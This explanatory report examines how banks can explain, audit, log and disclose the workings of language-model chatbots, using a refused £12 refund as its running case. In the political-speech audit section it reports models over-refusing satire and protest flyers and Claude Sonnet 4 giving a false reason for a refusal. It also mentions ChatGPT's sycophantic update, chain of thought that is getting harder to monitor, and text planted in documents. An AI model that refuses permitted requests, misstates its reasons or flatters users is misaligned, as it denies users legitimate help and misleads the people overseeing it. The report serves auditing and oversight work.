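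Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was working better than expected. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on deployed models. Lindsey also says the work is urgent because models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Lindsey's team does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

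The computation they need also limits their use. An autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activations for every token of a 2,000-token conversation with the bank would take 600,000 tokens. In May, Anthropic called this impractical for long transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing have since tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens, so that one description covers a longer passage. This helped to reveal invented results, which affect a whole passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that appears at only one point. Other tools produce less text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at each layer, though they present it as early work.

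In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. With ordinary improvements to the design of an image model, he writes, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret, and most neurons in very large language models are understandable too. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers could study the original model directly instead of a replacement, which would remove one source of error from attribution graphs. They would still have the harder job of working out how millions of neurons combined to produce one answer, such as the refusal of a refund.

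A bank that rents its model has to ask the provider to use these internal methods. A bank that runs a model with public weights has more options, since Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several such models, along with its training code. The bank would need staff who can tell a useful description from an invented one, and it would still have to confirm any suspicion by changing the prompt or the activations and checking the result.

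## Testing and logging a deployed chatbot

An auditor can find out how often the bank's chatbot wrongly refuses refunds, and which customers it refuses most, without knowing why it refused any particular request. The auditor sends the chatbot many messages whose right answers they already know and counts the results. This behavioural audit needs only black-box access, so a regulator, a journalist or a consumer group can carry one out if the bank does not.

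### Designing an audit

The auditor first decides what counts as harm, which depends on the chatbot's job. For the bank, it could be refusing a refund to a customer whose card agreement allows one. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that declining to answer a direct question may be poor service from a shop's chatbot but good service from a tutoring chatbot meant to get pupils to work out the answer.

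Next the auditor writes the test conversations. Real customers' messages are best, but collecting them takes time and money. Harvey and colleagues suggest using the sample questions that companies publish, because a chatbot should at least handle those well. The bank's auditor could write several hundred messages from customers who were in hospital and are entitled to a refund. The set should also include messages from customers who are not entitled to one, because otherwise a chatbot that refunds everybody would get a perfect score.

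To test for bias, the auditor makes a second version of each message that differs in only one attribute, such as the customer's name or dialect. The auditor can easily change something else by accident. Harvey and colleagues examined pairs of tweets that earlier researchers had used to test models for bias against African American English. The workers who rewrote the tweets in standard English had also made them more formal and often removed swear words. A model that responded badly to the original tweets may have been reacting to the swearing.

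*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which researchers presented the same medical cases under eight patient identities, combining four races with two sexes, in otherwise identical prompts. In one condition the case stated the patient's race and sex, and in another only the name suggested them. The researchers compared each identity with a white man, using the same case and the same random seed, a number that fixes the starting point for the software's random draws. People who test a deployed chatbot from outside usually cannot set the seed, so they have to send each message several times and compare how often each result occurs.

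The auditor should write the rules for scoring replies before reading any of them. A plain refusal is easy to recognise, but the chatbot may also offer half the refund or avoid the question, and those replies are harder to score. When there are thousands of replies, auditors often score them with a second language model and check a sample of the scores by hand.

The bank should repeat the audit whenever it edits the system prompt or replaces its documents, or when the provider changes the model. It should also keep some test messages secret, since a vendor that knows them can adjust the chatbot to pass.

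### How many conversations a bias test needs

Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 10% of eligible customers who write in standard English, and the auditor wants to know whether it refuses more of those who write in a dialect. A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each group:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two refusal rates. *z_α* is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist, and *z_β* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a rise from 10% to 13%, the auditor needs

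n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

conversations in each group, or about 3,540 in total. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps are expensive to find. A rise from 10% to 11.5% would take about 6,700 conversations per group.

This calculation treats the two groups as unrelated. If the auditor sends every message in both versions, fewer may be enough, because only the pairs with different results provide evidence of a gap. Suppose the chatbot refuses only the dialect version in 4% of pairs and only the standard version in 1%. The gap is still three percentage points, but the results differ in just 5% of pairs, and the auditor needs about

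(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 435

pairs. If most refusals depend on the random draw, however, the results will differ in about 20% of pairs and the saving disappears.

Sending one message 1,770 times would measure precisely how the chatbot handles that message, but a gap between identities might come from a single odd phrase in it. Sending 1,770 different messages reduces that risk. Comparing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight identities, auditors compare seven with the white man. If those comparisons were independent and each used the 5% level, at least one would produce a false alarm about 30% of the time even if the model had no bias. Auditors therefore apply a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons.

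The customer with the £12 fee has only her own conversation as evidence. Running the full test herself, at two minutes per conversation, would take about 118 hours. Even if an auditor ran it and proved the gap, that would not show that the chatbot refused her refund because of her dialect, since it would have refused most of these customers anyway. The audit could still justify a remedy for the whole group, such as having employees review every refusal from that period.

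### An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant

Many tests for bias examine a language model on its own. Harvey and colleagues instead tested Rufus, the chatbot that answers shoppers' questions in Amazon's US app and on its website. They used the same product as the public, as did the journalists who rated news answers for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union.

The researchers collected questions that Amazon had suggested or reported shoppers asking. They used a program based on linguists' descriptions of English dialects to rewrite each one in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then altered the questions in stages by removing capital letters, removing punctuation and adding typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts in the app by hand. Rufus consistently gave the same response when they repeated a prompt, so they sent each one only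 once.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard English. Much of the trouble came from product questions that left out the word "is", as African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions wrong (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. It got only 6 of 108 wrong (6%) when the question included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?"

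The 36 prompts were variants of a small number of questions, but a gap of 63 percentage points is large enough that a handful of conversations per group would usually reveal it. The audit also identified a specific problem that Amazon could fix by training Rufus to handle questions without "is". But nobody outside the company could tell whether the language model had misinterpreted the question or another part of the system had wrongly treated it as a search.

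Because a program wrote the dialect versions, Harvey and colleagues say the audit provides evidence of bias against text in these dialects but does not prove bias against the people who speak them. Real speakers may write to a chatbot differently.

The researchers also tried the cheaper method of building a copy of Rufus and testing it automatically. They combined OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a system prompt that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification, but two chatbots that rarely do either would match that often by chance. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product data, so the researchers could not use it to measure wrong answers. They advise against relying on a copy unless the auditor knows the underlying model and the system prompt, and warn that a copy may lack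 the original's filters.

### Salary advice and political flyers

Larger audits usually test the models behind chatbots, through the interface that providers offer to developers. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 20,000 requests each for advice on negotiating a salary. The candidates in the requests had the same qualifications and differed only in their names and pronouns.

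All four models recommended higher salaries to men. The average gap was $5,820, but it was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. Born and colleagues therefore put more weight on the direction of the gap than on its average size. The models also advised women to give higher priority to remote work and parental leave, and men to share options and relocation help, although the requests did not mention anyone's family.

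A single user would be unlikely to notice the gap between men's and women's recommendations, which was between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman only 54% to 65% of the time. A woman who compared her figure with a male colleague's could easily find that hers was higher.

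The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for a different kind of unequal treatment. The Board reviews Meta's content moderation decisions and gets its funding from a trust that Meta pays into, although it says Meta had no role in this research. In March 2026, it sent seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions to ten models from six companies, including Meta. It repeated each request five times and received 13,524 responses.

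Two of the requests asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests when they concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US, and 34% when they concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which punish criticism of the authorities. The models varied widely:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
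|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Oversight Board used small language models to sort the responses into refusals and answers. On 390 responses that people had also classified, the models matched the human classifications 97% of the time, so scoring errors cannot explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

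The gap might not be this large for other countries. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive jurisdictions, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 27. The margin is probably so wide because the thousands of responses concerned only ten places. Restrictive laws also cannot fully explain the refusals, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which has strong protection for free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions.

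The audit showed that some of the models' stated reasons were false. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, it said that "this applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote the flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each. A user who asked only about Erdogan would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

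The Oversight Board could not determine whether the models' behavior came from the training text, the later training that teaches a model how to respond, a deliberate restriction or a combination of these. The Board's results also do not show how ChatGPT, Gemini or any other finished product behaves, because it switched off the cloud companies' content filters and used its own one-line system prompt.

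### What auditors could learn with more access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access. In the refund case, an auditor could use them as follows:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Compare how often the chatbot refuses two groups |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | See that a name makes "cannot" slightly more likely, without sending the message hundreds of times |
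| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Search systematically for wording that triggers a wrong refusal |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests | Find out whether the provider rewarded refusals during training, or already knew about the gap |

Auditors with only black-box access can send a chatbot messages and read its replies, but it can receive far more different messages than anyone can test. They choose the messages they consider relevant and may miss rare failures. Auditors who have the model's weights can calculate which changes to a message would push the model towards a bad answer, and so find failures that a person would be unlikely to think of. They can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the provider tried to remove come back.

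Casper and colleagues add that black-box auditors cannot test the parts of a system separately. If the bank's chatbot never produces an insult, the model may not be generating any, or the filter may be blocking them. The bank would want to know which before replacing the filter. Black-box results are also little help in fixing the system. The developer can train the model on the failures the auditor found, but this may not fix the underlying fault.

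In one of their examples, an auditor may worry that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their political views. Black-box tests can only collect cases in which it does not. Showing that the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence. The same test would help less with dialect, because the model has to process the customer's wording to understand her, and some trace of her dialect will almost certainly remain. The auditor would still have to find out whether that trace affects the refund.

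Training records can reveal causes of a chatbot's behavior that are not obvious from its outputs or weights. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, an auditor with access to the company's records could have seen that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and could have tested the model for flattery.

Providers have reasons to refuse such access. An auditor might leak trade secrets or the model itself, and others could then misuse or copy the model. An audit may also expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the company's reputation or make it legally liable. According to Casper and colleagues, all publicly known external audits of leading models as of January 2024 had been black-box audits. They also report that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check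 an AI system than direct access to its source code.

Providers reasonably fear leaks, but they can reduce the risk without refusing access. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tools on the provider's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at its offices. Banks already give financial auditors confidential records under contracts and professional rules that punish disclosure. Providers also resist audits because they fear embarrassment or liability, which gives the public a reason to want audits.

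*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Such access creates fewer risks than deeper access, works with any kind of model, and lets auditors measure how the system behaves in practice. Auditors get this last advantage only if they test the system that customers use. An auditor who finds a fault in the bare weights does not yet know whether the bank's prompt and filters stop it from reaching customers. Testing the bare model through a developer interface, as the Oversight Board did, also leaves out the prompt and filters. It therefore makes sense for a bank to start with black-box tests of the finished chatbot and ask for deeper access when they reveal a gap that nobody can explain.

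### Turning test results into a score

A bank that runs dozens of tests may want to condense the results into a few numbers. *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It uses Garak, a free program that sends a chatbot prepared prompts and records its failures, and calculates separate scores out of ten for risks to the organisation, its users and other people.

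Each score starts with how often the chatbot fails. The metric multiplies this rate by 1.1 if nobody provoked the failure, by 0.77 if the user simply asked for something harmful, and by 0.44 if the user needed an advanced trick such as prompt injection. The reasoning is that a user who works hard to break the chatbot shares the blame. Another multiplier depends on the industry or the users' age. For example, false information counts three times as much for users over 65 as for those aged 18 to 29.

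The researchers tried the metric on a chatbot that answered questions about a university's rules, using three small models that are now old. The models wrote the requested scam messages in 62% to 99% of attempts, depending on the model, the system prompt and the kind of request. But the score for risk to other people never rose above 3.0 out of 10, which counts as "low".

The multipliers contribute to this reassuring result. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues rate the impact of chatbot failures as low in both education and finance, based on what data breaches cost in each industry and how many AI policies governments have made for it. Neither figure measures what a wrong answer costs a bank's customer, and a scam message does its recipient the same harm whichever industry's chatbot wrote it. Lowering the score for failures that require advanced tricks also works badly when an attacker plants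 text in a document, because the customer who gets the wrong answer did nothing to cause it.

The scores are more useful for comparing two versions of the same chatbot, since the tests are repeatable and the multipliers stay the same. Even then, the bank should read the individual failure rates, because a new version could write fewer scams but invent more policies, and a single score would not show this.

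### Several imperfect safeguards

Once testing finds failures, the bank has to reduce them. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, lists 30 safeguards for doing so. Stanley and Lettie searched a public database of AI incidents and kept 52 in which text generated by a chatbot or similar system had caused harm or could have done. They sorted the risks into ten categories, including false information, bad advice, leaks and biased statements.

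The report arranges the safeguards according to the "Swiss cheese" model from safety research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. The slices belong to six stages of a conversation, at which the bank could take measures such as these:

1. When the message arrives, ask the customer to confirm that she means a late-payment fee.
2. Before using the language model, send common requests to fixed rules or approved answers.
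3. While the model writes, use a tested system prompt and make sure the search returns the current card agreement.
4. After the model has written a draft, check it with a filter or compare it with another model's answer.
5. Have an employee review refusals that involve illness or hardship.
6. When the reply appears, show the relevant clause and explain how to appeal.

If three safeguards each miss 10% of wrong refusals and fail independently, only 0.1% get through all three. But the safeguards may share a weakness. If the model and the filter both misinterpret the same dialect, the filter will approve the refusals it should catch, so the bank has to test the whole chain as well as each part.

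Stanley and Lettie did not measure how well the safeguards work. They linked a safeguard to a risk if they found an example of somebody using it that way, or if they could explain to each other why it might help. They are sceptical of website disclaimers, a popular safeguard, because controlled studies do not support their supposed effect on users. New York City added such a disclaimer after its chatbot for businesses gave answers that conflicted with the city's policies.

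Every safeguard adds another possible cause of a refusal. A rule that blocks medical questions might stop the customer's message because it contains the word "hospital". The bank can discover this only if it records what each safeguard did.

### The record of a single answer

Suppose the customer complains three weeks after the chatbot refused her. To reconstruct what happened, the bank needs to have logged everything that shaped the reply:

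| Item | What to keep | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version, not just the product's name | A newer version may answer differently |
| System prompt | The full text in use at that moment | An employee can test whether one line caused the refusal |
| Conversation | Every turn, exactly as the software sent it | Earlier messages can change the answer |
| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves, in order, with their dates | A web page or an agreement may have changed since |
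| Tool calls | Each request the model made to other software, and the result | A lookup may have returned the wrong number of past refunds |
| Settings | Temperature, amount of reasoning, length limit and any random seed | They affect what the model writes and how much it varies |
| Filter actions | The original draft, the rule that the filter applied and the replacement text | The refusal may not have come from the model |

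The bank can use the log to look for the cause of the refusal by experiment, although the log does not contain the cause itself. An employee can resend the logged input 100 times. If the chatbot refuses 80 times, but only five times in another 100 runs with last year's card agreement replaced by the current one, the old agreement almost certainly contributed to the refusal. Without the log, the employee would have to guess what the model had received.

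A bank that rents its model from a provider can log only its own side of the exchange. It may not see the provider's additions to the prompt, the full chain of thought or why the provider's filter intervened. The provider may also withdraw the model version, after which the bank cannot repeat its experiments on it. Contracts can reduce both problems by requiring the provider to keep its own records and to give notice before it retires a version.

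Storage is cheap. A million conversations of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 gigabytes as plain English text, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The log would record that this customer was in hospital, how much she owes and what she wrote when she was upset. Stanley and Lettie count the leaking of personal data among the ten risks of public chatbots, and a complete log gives a thief or a curious employee much more to take.

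The bank can encrypt the logs, restrict who may open them and record every time somebody does. Removing names protects customers further, but it also removes the evidence an auditor would need to discover whether the chatbot treats people with foreign names worse. Replacing each name with another that suggests the same background preserves some of that evidence, but it does not help with dialect, which runs through the whole message.

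The bank also has to decide how long to keep the logs, within legal limits. If it deletes them after 90 days, nobody can reconstruct the chatbot's answer for a customer who notices the fee on her statement after four months. Keeping them for six years means holding millions of conversations about illness and debt that nobody complained about. One compromise is to delete most conversations after a few months, keep those that involve a refusal or a complaint for longer, and retain a small random sample for bias audits.

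## What must be disclosed and explained to users and regulators

The customer has no automatic right to see the bank's log or learn why its chatbot refused her request, even if the log is complete. People use "transparency" for three different legal duties: telling people they are talking to AI, documenting how a system works, and giving someone reasons for a decision. The bank could fulfil the first two and still not owe her an explanation of the £12.

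In the European Union (EU), most of these duties come from two laws. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. Both can apply to a British bank that serves customers in the EU. What the bank owes a customer there depends mainly on how much it lets the chatbot decide:

| What the chatbot does | Must she learn that it is AI? | Who must document it? | Can she demand reasons? |
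|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the refund rules | Yes | The language model's provider | No |
| Refuses her a £12 refund | Yes | The language model's provider | Probably not |
| Rejects her loan application | Yes | The model's provider, and from December 2027 the chatbot's provider too | Yes, under the GDPR |
| Assesses her credit for an employee, who then rejects her | Yes, if she talks to it | The same | Probably from December 2027, or now if the employee merely follows the assessment |

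Financial supervisors have further requirements, which mostly concern what a bank must be able to show them.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required the provider of a chatbot to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The requirement also covers chatbots already in use on that date. A bank that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name counts as the provider, even if it rents the language model. If the bank uses a vendor's finished product unchanged, the vendor has the duty.

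The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how the Commission expects firms to comply. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Commission, one prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but it considers reminders likely to be necessary where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks.

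The Commission says that a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own. Neither is the label "assistant", a general statement that a website uses AI, or a remark such as "this system uses LLMs". Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, but the Commission says that providers cannot rely on this exception when vulnerable members of the public may use the chatbot.

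The bank probably does not need to put a notice on its old scripted chatbot, because simple rule-based replies do not count as AI under the Act. It also does not have to mention AI when an employee properly reviews a model's draft and sends it to the customer.

The notice is meant to help people judge how far to trust what they read. It might prompt the customer to check her card agreement or ask for an employee. But she learns from it only that a machine refused her, which she may have guessed, and not whether the machine had the current agreement.

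Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Providers of systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks help show where a text came from but do not explain its content.

### Documenting the model and the chatbot

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which include the language models behind most new chatbots, to document those models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and tell firms that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the training content. For models that were already on the market when these duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation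 but not from the summary.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice, which includes a standard form for documenting models, partly makes up for banks' inability to develop language models themselves. A bank can learn from such documents what kinds of data the provider used and which uses it advises against. But the documents describe the model in general, so they cannot show why it refused a particular customer.

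Article 13 is stricter but applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but not a chatbot that only refunds late fees. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the deployer can interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output.

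The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed these high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU's lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use when the rules start have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches a loan chatbot in November 2027 would therefore not have to comply unless it later made such a change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

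The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office can order such a company to explain the system and provide access to it, and can also inspect the company's premises and appoint outside auditors. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers could give investigators much more than the black-box access that outside auditors have usually had. National authorities oversee a chatbot that a bank builds on another company's model.

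The Omnibus also allows the providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as customers' ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This would give a bank a clearer legal basis for checking whether its chatbot refuses some ethnic groups more often, though many customers might not want to disclose their ethnicity.

### Giving reasons for a decision

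The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Article 22 allows such decisions only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

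In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not.

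Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that makes this argument must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot have a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

A bank that let a language model decide on loans would have difficulty meeting this standard. The reasons the model gave might not describe the procedure it actually applied. The bank could rerun the application with a different income to produce the kind of comparison the Court accepted, but the result would also vary with the model's random sampling. A bank that uses the model only to extract facts, and makes the decision with fixed rules, can show the applicant both the procedure it applied and how a different income would have changed the result.

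The £12 fee is probably too small for these rights to apply, since losing it would not significantly affect most people. A low price alone does not rule the rights out. The contract in the Austrian case cost only €10 a month, but without it the customer had no access to the service.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. If the decision significantly affects someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

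A later paragraph of Article 86, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, limits this right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. The right is therefore likely to be used mainly for decisions in which an employee played a real part, because the GDPR's rules cover only fully automated ones. The line between the two is not always clear. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. According to an article on AlgoSoc, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

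The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027, so a customer who invoked the article before then would probably fail. The main EU duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that a chatbot is AI (AI Act, Article 50) | The chatbot's provider | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
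| Document a general-purpose model (AI Act, Article 53) | The model's provider | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | €15 million or 3% |
| Supply instructions for a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 13) | The system's provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses | €15 million or 3% |
| Explain a decision based on a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 86) | The deployer | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 | Set by each member state, or €15 million or 3% if the AI Office is in charge |
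| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Whoever controls the use of the personal data | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

In most of these cases the customer's claim is against the bank or another deployer, which may not have the information she wants. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, argues that EU law is getting better at determining who must explain a decision, but that it is often unclear whether anyone can reconstruct the decision. One of its examples is a customer service system that closes a complaint automatically.

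Piernot and Jankov describe such a decision as the product of a chain in which the deployer, its software vendor, the cloud company and the model's provider may each hold part of the evidence. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the later processing that shaped the result. After an update, it may then be impossible to tell which version produced the disputed decision.

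The bank can fill some of these gaps by keeping better logs, but it needs the provider's help with the rest. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the chatbot's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the suppliers must give. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The Act requires no such agreement for a chatbot that handles only fees, so the bank has to negotiate access in its contract. It should do so before it signs, since a large provider has little reason to grant special access to a customer that already depends on it.

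### Why strict banking rules would exclude language models

Financial supervisors approach explanations from another direction. They want to know whether a bank understands its own models well enough to control them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Much of it never mentions explainability, but it contains requirements that a bank can hardly meet without it:

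- Directors and senior managers must understand the models well enough to challenge them.
- The bank must document each model's theory, assumptions, logic and limits.
- People who did not develop the model must check that it is conceptually sound.
- The bank must monitor the model and follow a set procedure when it changes.

A language model fails several of these requirements if supervisors read them strictly, because nobody can fully explain its output and the provider may not reveal how it trained the model. Independent reviewers may also lack correct answers to check the output against, since a chatbot's task is much broader than predicting who will repay a loan. It is also unclear what counts as a change to such a model.

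The guidance also becomes stricter as the risk rises, and some supervisors treat poor explainability as a sign of risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out the irony that a bank then faces the strictest explanation requirements for the models it finds hardest to explain.

Supervisors differ most in how they treat models from outside suppliers. Under the Emirati standards, a bank that does not fully understand such a model must consider it unfit for purpose, which would rule out any rented language model. Japanese guidance allows the bank to work with the best information available. The 2011 US guidance in the review lets a bank rely more on testing how changes in the input affect the output and on comparisons with other models. In a 2021 handbook, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adds that a bank should decide whether a model is explainable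 enough for its particular use.

Canada has extended its requirements through a new version of guideline E-23 on model risk, which its financial supervisor completed in September 2025 and which takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that banks and insurers had less than a year left to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Under the 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, the people who check a model were expected to make sure that everyone concerned could understand it. No bank could do this for a language model if supervisors took the wording literally, but if they accept an explanation suited to each reader, a bank could show customers the rule and its own managers the test results.

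### The safeguards supervisors could accept instead

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write in their own name rather than for the BIS, propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off between explainability and performance. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under varied conditions. If the complex model were clearly and significantly better, the supervisor could allow it even though it did not fully meet the standard for explainability. In return, the bank would need other safeguards:

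- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
- continuous monitoring of its output
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it proves faulty

For the bank's chatbot, a stability test could mean sending the same refund request 100 times each week and investigating any jump in the share of refusals. A circuit breaker could pass all fee questions to employees if refusals doubled within an hour. Neither would explain a particular refusal, but the bank could notice a faulty update before thousands of customers received wrong answers. A chatbot that has refused dialect speakers more often from the start would pass both checks, because its refusal rate would not change.

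Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would grant these waivers only to models whose "explainability gap is limited", and it is doubtful that a language model qualifies. The required comparison with simpler models also gives different results for conversation and for refund decisions. A language model understands customers' messages far better than a script does, so the bank could easily justify using it for conversation. A short list of rules may decide on a £12 refund just as well, and is much easier to explain. A supervisor who applied the proposal carefully would probably let the model talk to the customer but not decide on her refund.

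They suggest tighter limits for models that help calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the calculated requirement. An error in that calculation could threaten the bank's solvency, while a chatbot's error about a late fee harms one customer at a time.

Their review also found that existing guidance on model risk does not explicitly cover a bank's duties to the people its models affect. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to add these duties, including simple explanations and a way to complain. They consider a statement such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" more useful to a layperson than a technical account. The Court of Justice accepted much the same kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

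Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, has also called on banks and regulators to focus on decisions rather than academic analysis when they assess language models, and to make use of what is distinctive about these models, according to Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*. A bank that followed this advice would presumably ask whether its employees and customers have enough information to make a sound decision, instead of trying to account for billions of weights. This goal is more realistic, but a persuasive explanation can make people feel ready to decide even when it is false. The bank would therefore have to measure how good their decisions are rather than how confident they feel.

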